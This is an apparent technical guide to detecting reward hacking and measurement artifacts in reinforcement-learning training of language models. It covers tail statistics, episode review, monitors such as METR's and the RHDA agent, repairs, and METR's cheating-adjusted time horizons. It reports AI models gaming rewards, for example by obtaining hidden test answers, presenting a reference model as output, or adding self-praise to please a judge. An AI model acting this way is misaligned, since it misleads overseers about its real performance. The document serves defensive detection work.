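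Everitt and colleagues use the same arithmetic to study how an agent can avoid corrupt states, rather than how a reader can find them. They study quantilisation, in which an agent chooses at random among high-reward states instead of seeking the highest, and find that it can limit the damage when high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Under the same conditions, a reader who samples high-reward episodes will seldom find a fault.

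An artifact can also produce rewards too low to reach the top. If the honest rewards are distributed as in the mixture example, but the artifact's rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the artifact accounts for about 0.002 per cent of episodes with rewards above 3, compared with 0.1 per cent of the whole log. Reading the highest-reward episodes is then less likely to find the artifact than reading the same number at random. Reading another part of the distribution would not help much, because even near a reward of 1.3, where the artifact is most concentrated, it accounts for only about 0.4 per cent of episodes.

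Training can still reinforce such an artifact. If a fault records 3 euros for a conversation that sold nothing, that conversation does not stand out in a log full of 10-euro sales, but it gets the full advantage in a group where the other seven attempts also sold nothing. Errors that lower a reward or drop the episode from the log never reach the top under any of these schemes.

### Which tail is heavier

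Normal distributions thin out very quickly, and the answer can change when extreme values are more common. Consider rewards that measure speedups. Every episode has a true speedup of at least 1, and one in a thousand also contains an artifact that adds an error of at least 1, independent of the true speedup. For whichever quantity has the heavier tail, let the chance of exceeding x be 1/x². For the other, let it be 1/x⁴. The share of episodes with artifacts is then:

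| Logged reward | Errors have the heavier tail | True speedups have the heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 12% | 0.14% |
| Above 100 | 91% | 0.10% |
| Above 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.10% |

If measurement errors have a heavier tail than true speedups, nearly all extreme rewards come from errors. But if true speedups have the heavier tail, artifacts are no more common among the highest-reward episodes than in the whole log, however high the engineer sets the threshold.

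Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of the left-hand case. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Their theorem assumes that:

- the error and the true outcome are independent;
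- the true outcome has a finite mean;
- the error is subexponential, a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed;
- the true outcome's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of x.

As the reward threshold rises, the average true outcome above it then returns to the average over all episodes, so the highest-reward episodes are on average no better than a random selection. The theorem is symmetric in the two terms of the sum, so exchanging them gives the right-hand column, where the average *error* above the threshold returns to its overall average.

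Kwa and colleagues also prove a favourable result for errors that are independent of the true outcome and have a tail that thins out faster than any exponential. If true outcomes have no upper limit, the average true outcome among episodes above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine how well a measure tracks the goal among the cases that score highest on it. When errors have a heavy tail and the goal has an upper limit, the correlation within this group can turn negative. An episode with a poor true outcome needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and with heavy-tailed errors, the larger the error needed, the further past the threshold the episode tends to land. They suggest as a rough guide that, with an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14 per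 cent can be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A reward that agrees well with the true outcome over the whole log can therefore be a poor guide to quality among the highest-reward episodes.

The task determines which case applies. Kwa and colleagues give stock trading as an example of a heavy-tailed true outcome, because a few trades bring huge real gains or losses. An engineer reading the most profitable trades should expect many of the profits to be real.

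Kwa and colleagues used two reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random text and 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. Reward models are networks trained to predict human ratings, and their predictions serve as rewards for training language models. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, but one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and a sample of this size provides little information about errors rarer than one in 30,000. The result does not apply to timers or sales counters, where one misplaced decimal point can multiply a reward by a hundred.

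### Errors that depend on the outcome

The least realistic assumption is that measurement error is independent of true performance. This is impossible with pass-or-fail rewards, because an episode can pass falsely only if it should have failed. Episodes that exploit the measurement also tend to do so instead of doing the task. For example, the GenProg candidate that deleted its target files got a perfect score without repairing anything.

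*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of true outcomes. To see why this matters, suppose true outcomes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error in an episode with true outcome T follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/T, so worse episodes have larger errors on average. The error has a light tail for any fixed T, but over the whole log the chance of an error above x is 1/(1 + x), which is a very heavy tail. Episodes with an error of 9 have an average true outcome of 0.2, one fifth of the overall average.

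Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample that uses only normal errors. True outcomes are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the outcome lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and otherwise there is no error. A reward above 10 then requires either a true outcome ten standard deviations above the mean or an outcome between −1 and 1 with an error of about five standard deviations. The second is far more likely. They state that the average true outcome tends to 0 as the reward threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because outcomes near 1 require the smallest error to reach a given threshold. Their conclusion still holds, since the average true outcome stays bounded however high the reward.

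El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a more realistic case, a recommender that adjusts its suggestions to what a user says she prefers. The measure of user satisfaction underestimated how strongly past suggestions shape those preferences. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, measured and true satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The setting with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099, but its true satisfaction was 986. The best setting had a true satisfaction of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple model strong evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that a measure can be accurate for most candidates and still badly overrate the one it ranks first.

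Experiments with language models also point to dependence. Gao and colleagues treated the scores of one large reward model as the true reward, because human judgements would have been expensive to collect. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, then optimised language models against the small ones. They did this with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers (up to 60,000 in their tests) and keeps the one with the highest score, and so selects directly from the top tail. As the small model's score rose, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

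If the errors had been normally distributed and independent of the true score, the true score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues infer that the errors had a different distribution or that some other mechanism was involved. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, so they think the true score fell because the errors depended on it, though they do not rule out heavy-tailed errors in the models that Gao and colleagues used. This dependence makes it more useful to read the highest-reward episodes, because the false rewards there belong to poor episodes. A reader can recognise missing work more easily than a small error in the score of a good answer.

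### How training changes the mixture

These calculations describe one batch, but the proportions change during training. If the policy can trigger the artifact, the artifact's share of episodes grows. The next table uses the same two reward distributions as the mixture example and varies only that share. The last column gives the distance from the batch mean to a typical artifact's reward of 4.

| Artifacts among all episodes | Chance that ten random episodes include one | Chance that ten episodes above 3 include one | Standard deviations above the batch mean |
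|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 45% | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 99% | 4.0 |
| 1% | 10% | over 99.9% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.04 |

Reading the highest-reward episodes has the largest advantage over random sampling while the artifact is rare. By the time the artifact appears in half the episodes, a random sample of ten will almost certainly include it, but most of the damage to the policy has already happened. When it appears in 99 per cent of episodes, a reward of 4 is typical, and the outliers are the episodes without it, which lie about 3.7 standard deviations below the mean. Someone who starts reading at this point will see the same behaviour in almost every episode and will have little to compare it with unless they also read some from early in the run.

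The link-sending habit took about 72 updates to reach half of all episodes, but the timing in real runs is harder to predict. Deng and colleagues used five complete training runs to estimate the median onset in five other runs of the same recipe, and the estimate was off by 23.5 per cent on average. Their simulator, which they fitted to runs of a smaller model, reduced the error to 11.3 per cent. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) classifies hacking as emerging gradually in 67 per cent of cases, suddenly in 24 per cent and intermittently in 9 per cent. A gradual rise leaves time for several rounds of reading, but a sudden one can start and finish between two rounds.

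With pass-or-fail rewards, inspecting passing episodes becomes more useful as false passes become more common. Suppose false passes rise from 0.1 to 10 per cent of episodes while honest passes stay at 40 per cent. One pass in five is then false, and reading 14 passes chosen at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. Before the rise, the same chance required reading about 1,200.

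Training also raises the rewards of honest episodes, which can hide an artifact whose reward stays fixed. Suppose the mean reward of honest episodes rises from 0 to 3, while that of artifacts stays at 4 and artifacts still make up one episode in a thousand. The share of artifacts in the top 0.22 per cent of the log then falls from 38 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. An artifact that would have been easy to find in the first week may be almost impossible to find from the rewards a month later, even though the recording fault is still there.

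Some artifacts can dominate the average reward while remaining rare. When developers train on human preferences, they often subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how much the policy's choices differ from the starting policy's. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion episodes at the start, and the policy changes so that they occur once in a thousand. The mean reward rises by at least 1, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013. If the starting rewards followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, making rewards above 1,000 that frequent would require a KL divergence of about 500.

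A policy of this kind would behave normally in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and collect an enormous false reward in the remaining one. Someone reading random episodes would usually miss it, but could find it at any stage of the run by reading the highest-reward episode in the batch. Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training will find such a policy, only that the policy would incur little penalty, and they note that it cannot occur if the reward is bounded.

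## Reading the highest-reward episodes

A review of high-reward episodes is a small audit that a training team repeats throughout a run. A reviewer picks episodes from the log, works out how each one earned its reward, and tests any explanation that looks wrong. How much the review finds depends heavily on what the training system saved and which episodes the reviewer reads.

### What to store

The reader needs the records behind each reward as they arrived, before the pipeline merged or deleted any of them. If she has only the transcript and a final reward of 20 euros for a sales chatbot's conversation, she can see that the customer bought something, but not why the reward is 20 instead of 10.

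| What to store | In the sales example | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw events | Both payment records, with identifiers and times | Whether one payment produced two records |
| Reward components | Revenue and any bonuses or penalties, each before weighting | Which part made the total high |
| Environment state | The shop's order list before and after the conversation | Whether a sale took place |
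| Code version | The versions and settings of the checkout page, pipeline and reward function | Whether the same events would earn the same reward today |

Reviewers can use the environment state to answer questions that they can't answer from the score alone, such as the one about the lost life in Q\*bert. The code version matters whenever a team fixes something mid-run, because the log then contains rewards measured in two different ways.

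Saving all this for millions of episodes may cost too much. A team can keep full records for the top episodes and a random sample, and short records for the rest, but the system has to select those episodes before it deletes anything.

### Which episodes to read

Most of the reading belongs among the highest-reward episodes, because errors that inflate reward are concentrated there. Ranking episodes within each task works better than ranking the whole log, because tasks differ in the rewards they allow. The CUDA-L1 task whose answer is always zero gave a speedup of about 120. Its episodes could fill the top of an overall ranking and hide a false speedup of 5 on a task where 1.2 would be good. If there are too many tasks for one session, the reader can sample them at random, giving extra weight to tasks the policy seldom solves, because false passes make up a larger share of all passes on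 those tasks.

With pass-or-fail rewards, hundreds of episodes can tie for the highest reward. Sorting often leaves tied episodes in their original order, so the first ten may all come from one machine or one easy task. Sampling randomly from the tied episodes removes this ordering bias.

Each suspect episode also needs an ordinary one for comparison, from the same task and checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy at one training step). A chatbot that sends the confirmation link twice may seem merely attentive until the reader sees that conversations logged at 10 euros contain the link once. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) applies the same idea to automatic detection by giving a language model a cluster of episodes and asking it to flag the outliers. The 517 episodes in its dataset average 26.5 messages, so at that length ten suspects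 and ten matches would come to about 530 messages.

The reader should repeat the selection at several checkpoints, including one near the start of the run, and use the same tasks where possible. A habit that looks normal in any single answer can stand out if it was absent 200 steps earlier.

A few episodes drawn at random from the whole log show how common a fault is, which the highest-reward episodes cannot. The same limit applies to the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. In the dataset, 103 runs show unprompted reward hacking, but METR warns against treating the frequency of such labels as a base rate because it chose many of the runs for their unusual scores.

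For a run with 100 tasks, one session might cover the top episode from each of 15 tasks, 15 matched episodes and 10 random ones. At five minutes each, those 40 episodes take a little over three hours.

### What the reader looks for

The reader first checks whether the outcome happened. An order list shows whether the customer bought anything, and a test on fresh inputs shows whether a program works. In one run in METR's collection, the task was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. The agent presented the existing reference model as the script's output, so the script had less to do and did no fine-tuning.

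If the outcome did happen, the reader traces the reward back to the event that produced it. In the sales example, she finds two payment records with the same order number and sees that the customer reloaded the page between them. She then searches the rest of the log for the same fault. Suppose double counts appear in 30 of the 40 conversations where the chatbot sent the link twice, and in only 2 of the 400 where it sent it once. Random page reloads would not produce that difference. The chatbot's behaviour makes the fault more likely, so training can spread it.

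People reading episodes need a rule for what counts as evidence, particularly when several of them share the work. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands show its purpose. The model's written reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning. Attempts that the agent later undid, or that the environment blocked, still count. Language models read every run, and people checked each counted finding by hand against the commands, the instructions and the scoring code. Eleven borderline cases are listed separately, so anyone who would classify them differently can recount.

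A team looking for measurement artifacts should drop the condition about purpose, because training reinforces accidental exploits too. The team can treat blocked attempts that earned no reward as less urgent, although they show what the policy has started to try.

Language models can do much of the first reading. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes how one team prepared a model's instructions. The team turned an informal description of each behaviour into a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples, then tried them on 100 random runs. It checked samples of the flagged cases, compared the results with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts and rewrote the instructions several times. It then had a second model argue against the flags.

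The share of flagged runs that are false alarms depends strongly on how rare the fault is. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, cites METR's finding that 18 of 789 runs by GPT-5 contained exploits. It also cites METR's error rates for an automatic monitor, which missed 16.7 per cent of exploits and wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of honest runs. A monitor with those rates would flag about 50 of the 789 runs, of which 15 would be real exploits and about 35 would be false alarms, and it would miss three exploits. A person would then read 50 runs instead of 789, but a team that rejected every flagged run without reading it would mostly be rejecting honest work.

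In METR's tests on MALT, the best monitors caught 80 to 90 per cent of the targeted behaviour while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the benign runs. Access to the model's written reasoning made little difference to how well the monitors detected reward hacking. METR suspects this is because a reward hack has to appear in the agent's output, for instance in its code.

### Confirming and repairing a fault

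An explanation the engineer reaches by reading is still a hypothesis, but she can test it with the stored records. She runs the original events through the original code and checks that the reward is again 20 euros. Then she removes the duplicate payment record, changes nothing else, and runs the code again. If the reward drops to 10 euros, she has found the cause of the excess. She can then test whether the chatbot's habit triggers the duplicate by running new conversations, half with one link and half with two.

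The repair should give the episode its correct reward, which is not always zero. The double-counted sale, for example, was a real sale worth 10. If the team sets that reward to zero while the other seven conversations in the group keep their 10, the episode's advantage becomes −2.65, the same size as the false advantage but negative.

For a false pass, zero is correct. Take a group of eight with three real passes, one false pass and four failures. Under GRPO, the options are:

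| Treatment of the false pass | Its advantage | Advantage of each real pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it as a pass | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Remove it from the group | none | +1.15 | −0.87 |
| Score it as a failure | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

Removing an episode with a false pass only stops it from reinforcing the behaviour, while scoring it as a failure also discourages the behaviour, provided the reader was right that the pass was false.

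Fixing a test can also make it reject honest work. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the whole cycle with three language-model agents. One looks for ways to pass a test without doing the task, another changes the test to block the exploit, and a third attempts the task honestly. The system keeps a change only if the honest attempt still passes.

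To save time, the researchers replaced the honest agent on KernelBench with a single reference solution. The agent that wrote the repairs then blocked a legitimate way of compiling GPU code, and nobody noticed at the time because the reference solution didn't use it. A team that repairs a checker should test the repaired checker on varied honest solutions, which can include the real successes found in earlier reading sessions.

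Fixing one exploit usually leaves others open. In one task that Zhong and colleagues examined, agents had to set up a virtual display and found three unrelated ways to pass without doing so. Their automated repairs cut the success rate of previously published exploits on KernelBench from 62 per cent to zero, but only from 50 to 39 per cent on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models from Poolside, describes a sensible process of repairing benchmark tasks and then checking the new runs. Poolside found that all four of its agent benchmarks let a model obtain reference solutions to some degree, either from leftover version history or by searching the web. It removed the version history, ran every reported score on the repaired tasks, and then had a judge model and human reviewers search the new runs for both behaviors. They found no significant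 reward hacking. Checking the new runs was necessary because removing the version history did not prevent models from finding solutions on the web.

### CHERRL: biases planted on purpose

Methods for detecting when a policy began to exploit a fault are hard to test, because normally nobody knows when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting the faults themselves, in an environment called CHERRL. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model with four billion parameters, on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (instructions to follow) and HealthBench (medical questions).

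A larger model judged each answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and gave it a clean score from 0 to 1. The same larger model also served as a second judge, which looked for one planted preference and nothing else. The policy learned from

logged reward = clean score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the second judge found the preferred feature and 0 if it did not. The four preferences were for particular words, a friendly tone, praise of the answer by itself, and a fixed layout. The researchers stored both parts of the reward, so they could watch the clean score stall or fall while the logged reward kept rising.

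Four preferences and two task sets made eight runs, and the policy learned to exploit the preference in six of them. It did not discover the friendly tone on VerInstruct or the fixed layout on HealthBench, and Wang and colleagues suggest that those features were too rare in answers to such tasks.

They dated the exploitation using the average gap between the logged reward and the clean score, together with the prevalence of the feature among outputs with a logged reward of at least 0.99. These outputs show directly how the feature becomes concentrated at the top of the reward range, because an answer with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to qualify, while one without it needs 0.99.

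The researchers smoothed both signals over five steps and ignored the prevalence at any step with fewer than 20 such outputs. They defined the onset as the first step at which both signals passed their thresholds. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the prevalence (15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent), which gave 12 onsets for each run. They used the most frequent as the reference onset and the earliest and latest as its range. *SimHack* instead defines the onset as the point at which half of all episodes exploit the loophole.

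| Run | Reference onset (range) | Date from RHDA | Date from isolated-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |

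The onsets range from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues link these differences to how often each feature accompanied good answers during the first 60 steps. On HealthBench, good answers were about as likely as poor ones to have a friendly tone (odds ratio 1.02), and exploitation of that preference started first. The odds of self-praise were little more than half as high in good answers as in poor ones (0.57), and its exploitation started almost 400 steps later. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the earliest exploits will tend to appear in decent answers, where a reader has the least reason to suspect them.

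Once exploitation began, it could spread quickly. In the HealthBench run with preferred words, prevalence rose from 20 per cent at step 93 to 60 per cent at step 111. A team that read episodes only at steps 50 and 150 would have missed the whole rise. The fixed layout on VerInstruct spread far more slowly, probably because it was difficult for the small model to produce. When explicitly told to use each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the layout in 66 per cent of attempts and the other features in at least 95 per cent.

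### Reading across checkpoints

RHDA, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, is a language model with tools for reading and analysing a training log. Wang and colleagues gave it only what an ordinary log might contain: training steps, prompts, outputs, rubrics and the rescaled total reward. They did not give it the clean score or tell it which preference they had planted. The agent compared early outputs with late ones, proposed a possible shortcut, measured how common the shortcut was at steps in between, and narrowed the search to the steps where it became common.

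The better of two versions found exploitation in all six runs. In five of them, its dates were 4 to 16 steps from the reference. In the slow layout run, its date was 82 steps late but still within the range.

The isolated-step monitor read three outputs from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, without comparing the steps. It missed all three HealthBench runs, even though it could read the policy's written reasoning, which RHDA could not. Showing it the rewards did not help. A friendly closing line looks harmless in any one medical answer, but it is a sign of exploitation when it has become standard across answers.

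The comparison does not isolate the effect of reading across checkpoints, because RHDA also read far more, using an average of about 1.7 million tokens per run compared with 0.1 million for the monitor. When Wang and colleagues restricted RHDA to very few tool calls, it placed some onsets near the end of the run. General coding agents that could search the same logs also detected exploitation in all six runs, but they dated its onset less accurately, with total errors of 198 to 420 steps compared with 120 for RHDA. Being able to search the whole log may therefore account for most of the gain in detection, while RHDA's search procedure mainly improved the dating.

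All six test runs contained exploitation, so the results give no false-alarm rate. The two runs without exploitation would have been a natural control, but they were not included in the test. RHDA's explanations were less reliable than its dates. Its other version dated self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but described it as a formatting template, which would have led a team to change the wrong thing when repairing the judge.

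A reader who compares only the first and last checkpoints can detect an exploit but misdate its onset. An early development version of RHDA, running on a different model, looked mainly at those two checkpoints on the VerInstruct run with preferred words. It correctly concluded that the policy was exploiting the judge, but it dated the onset to step 631, the last checkpoint, whereas the reference onset is step 116.

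People can avoid this with the search method RHDA used, which Wang and colleagues recommend for manual audits. Once a reader has noticed a candidate shortcut, she measures its prevalence at widely spaced checkpoints, finds the interval where it rises, and reads outputs from more checkpoints within that interval. In a run of 640 steps with a checkpoint at every step, checking 16 checkpoints spaced 40 steps apart and then halving the interval about five times would narrow a clear rise to a single step. The reader also has to sample enough outputs at each checkpoint. If the true prevalence is 20 per cent, a random sample of ten outputs has an 11 per cent chance of containing no example, while a sample of 20 has about a 1 per cent chance.

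Wang and colleagues also checked whether people agree on how prominent the shortcut is in an answer. Five of the team independently labelled it as absent, weak or dominant in 120 answers from four runs, with equal numbers from before, around and after the onset. They saw the answers in random order, without steps or rewards. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.897. All five agreed on 85 answers, and only one of the other 35 was labelled both "absent" and "dominant".

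The readers had practised on examples and had a definition of the shortcut in front of them, so the audit measures how consistently people recognise a known shortcut. Discovering an unknown shortcut is the harder part of a real review, and the audit does not measure how often readers would do so.

A planted preference is also easier to find than many logging faults. The bonus in CHERRL depends on something in the text of the answer, so a reader can always find the cause there. When a payment record arrives twice, the transcript may not show it. CUDA-L1's timing fault did depend on the generated code, but a reader had to know how the timer worked to see why the code appeared fast. CHERRL supports comparing checkpoints and searching for habits that become more common, but it does not estimate how many duplicate records or broken timers the same reading would reveal.

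### The checkpoint trained on the fault

Fixing the measurement changes future rewards but does not change the policy's current weights. Suppose the sales chatbot now sends the link twice in 99 per cent of conversations, and the team fixes the double count. If the second link neither helps nor harms sales, conversations with it get the same average reward as those without it, so training does not systematically remove the habit.

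Even if the second link reduces sales somewhat, the habit may fade slowly, because only about 8 per cent of groups of eight would include a conversation without that link.

It is safer to return to a checkpoint from before the habit spread and retrain with the repaired reward, but this requires knowing accurately when the habit began. A team that dated the habit in the VerInstruct run to step 631 and went back 20 steps would still start from a policy that had exploited the judge for about 500 steps.

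Even if the onset is identified accurately, returning to that step doesn't go back far enough, because the habit was already common enough by then to pass a threshold. In CHERRL, 15 to 30 per cent of the highest-reward outputs contained the feature by the onset. In the layout run, a smoothed measure of prevalence had reached 20 per cent by step 171, 130 steps before the reference onset at step 301. The team should look for a checkpoint where the habit is no more common than it was at the start of training.

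Retraining takes compute, and the later checkpoint may also have learned something useful. In downstream tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training on the clean reward. The policy that learned self-praise scored 36.1, below the starting score, so it had no gain on that benchmark to preserve. The policy that learned preferred words scored 44.4 and had kept part of the gain.

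If a team decides to continue from the later checkpoint, it should first test whether the habit persists in the repaired environment, and test again as training goes on. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, likewise recommends that reports of reward hacking state whether the behaviour continues after someone closes the loophole. The team should also check high-reward episodes from after the habit began to spread, because such episodes are often reused to train other models and can pass the habit on to them.

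### How METR counts exploited runs

Evaluators read episodes for a similar reason, to find out whether a model's score reflects what it can do. They test finished models, whose weights stay fixed, so an evaluation can show how often a model exploits faulty scoring, but not when the behavior began in training or how it spread.

Zhong and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that OpenAI's o3 model engaged in reward hacking in 30.4 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. The reliability of that figure depends on how METR found the cases. Later in 2025, METR described its general method for finding such runs, which was to look for anomalous scores, search transcripts for words such as "hack" and "exploit", and use language models to classify some of the runs. People then reviewed every run before METR added it to its collection of reward-hacking cases.

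Manual review removes false alarms but cannot catch exploits that the filters missed. If METR filtered o3's runs before reviewing them manually, the true share of runs with exploits is more likely to be above 30.4 per cent than below it, because the filters could easily have missed an exploit that produced an ordinary score and used no suspicious words.

The figure is also specific to the tasks and test set-up, as *EvalSafetyGap* stresses. A small independent replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, ran o3 ten times on a single RE-Bench task, and a language-model judge found reward hacking in all ten runs. Clearer instructions made no difference, but an instruction with more information about the situation reduced the count to three in ten. An average over many tasks can therefore hide one task on which nearly every high score is false, which is another reason to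 sample within tasks.

By June 2026, exploited runs had become common enough to make one of METR's main measurements unusable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. This length is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, for example, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The time horizon then depended on what METR did with those runs:

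| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

How an evaluator counts cheating runs can greatly change the result. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, with two honest successes, two honest failures and six runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 20 per cent if the cheating runs count as failures, 50 per cent if the evaluator discards them, and 80 per cent if they count as successes. The task would then be beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it, or well within it, respectively.

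Each treatment makes an untested assumption about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes it would never have succeeded. Discarding them assumes it would have succeeded as often as in its honest runs, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on hard tasks. In METR's case, discarding them also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

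METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

A training team faces an easier question than METR does. It has to decide what reward an episode deserved, and a false pass deserves zero whatever the policy might have achieved honestly. But both the training team and METR must first find the exploited runs. An undetected cheating run counts as an honest success under all three of METR's treatments, just as an undetected false pass keeps its full reward in training.

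## Jumps and pile-ups in the reward distribution

A team can read episodes for only a few hours at a time, and an exploit can spread between sessions. A program can summarise the rewards of every batch with very little computation, and a sudden change in those summaries gives the engineers a reason to read now and a list of episodes to start with. The mean reward, which most teams plot first, is one of the worst summaries for this purpose.

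In the sales chatbot example, correctly logged rewards average 10 euros with a standard deviation of 3. In batches of 1,000 conversations, chance moves the mean by about 0.09 euros from batch to batch. A fault that logs one conversation in a thousand at 20 euros raises the mean by 0.01, too little to notice against that noise. If the fault affects one conversation in a hundred, the mean rises by 0.1, which is still about the size of the noise, and real improvement in the chatbot routinely produces rises that large. But that same fault rate moves the 99th percentile, the reward that only 1 per cent of conversations reach, from 17 to 20 euros.

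### What each statistic shows

| Statistic | A fault that inflates rewards | Honest learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Barely moves it while the fault is rare | Raises it gradually |
| Maximum | Can make it jump after one episode | Usually raises it slowly |
| 99th percentile | Makes it jump once about 1 per cent of episodes contain the fault | Raises it roughly in step with the other percentiles |
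| Share at the ceiling | Raises it, sometimes on tasks the policy could not solve | Raises it, usually on easy tasks first |
| Repeated identical values | Can produce one odd value again and again | Produces repeats at natural values, such as the price of a product |
| Spread within a task | Widens it while some attempts trigger the fault, narrows it once all do | Widens it while some attempts succeed, narrows it once all do |
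| Each reward component | Often raises one while the others stall or fall | Often raises several together |

The maximum reward reacts fastest to measurement artifacts, since a misplaced decimal point shows up the first time it happens. It also rises with batch size, as in the optimizer's curse, even when the policy has not changed. When rewards have an upper limit, the maximum stops being useful once an episode legitimately reaches that limit.

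Upper percentiles depend much more on how common the fault is than on its size. In the sales example, a fault in one conversation in a thousand leaves the 99th percentile at 17.1, and even a fault in one in a hundred moves the 95th only from 14.9 to 15.2. Plotting several percentiles therefore helps. The 99.9th changes earliest, but in a batch of 1,000 it depends on one or two episodes and is almost as noisy as the maximum.

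With pass-or-fail rewards, most of the statistics in the table reduce to the pass rate, p. The mean and the share of episodes at the ceiling both equal p, and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The breakdown by task still adds information. If one of 100 equally sampled tasks goes from no passes to all passes, the overall pass rate rises by one percentage point, while that task's pass rate rises from 0% to 100%.

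Rewards may not separate cheating from success. In the coding runs that Deng and colleagues collected for *SimHack*, a program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or the weaker check that the loophole exposed, so an honest solution and a hack both earned 3.5. The same runs suggest that a steady pass rate can also be suspicious. Policies that trained on easy problems first tended to start hacking earlier, possibly because genuine solutions are rarer among the hard problems at the end, so hacks face less competition. If the solutions in such a run are honest, the pass rate should drop when the hard problems arrive, so a level pass rate is a reason to read the passing programs.

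Interpreting repeated values requires some knowledge of the pipeline. A timer that returns a default when it crashes will produce the same speedup for unrelated programs, but so will harmless rounding. When training CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues rounded measured speedups towards 1 at two decimal places, so 1.118 became 1.11 and 0.992 became 1.00. This creates a pile-up at 1.00 even when the timer works correctly. Counting repeats before the rounding step avoids mistaking that pile-up for a fault.

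GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group of attempts at the same task, so the spread of rewards within a task is already a standard measurement. *Training Metrics*, from the documentation of verl-omni, a library for training image and video generators, defines a metric for the share of groups whose rewards are all identical. It suggests that a value persistently above 0.5 means saturated rewards or badly chosen task difficulty, and treats a falling average spread as an earlier warning of saturation. Neither metric distinguishes a task the policy has mastered from one where every attempt triggers the same fault. The share of groups with identical rewards also doesn't distinguish mastered tasks from those where every attempt fails.

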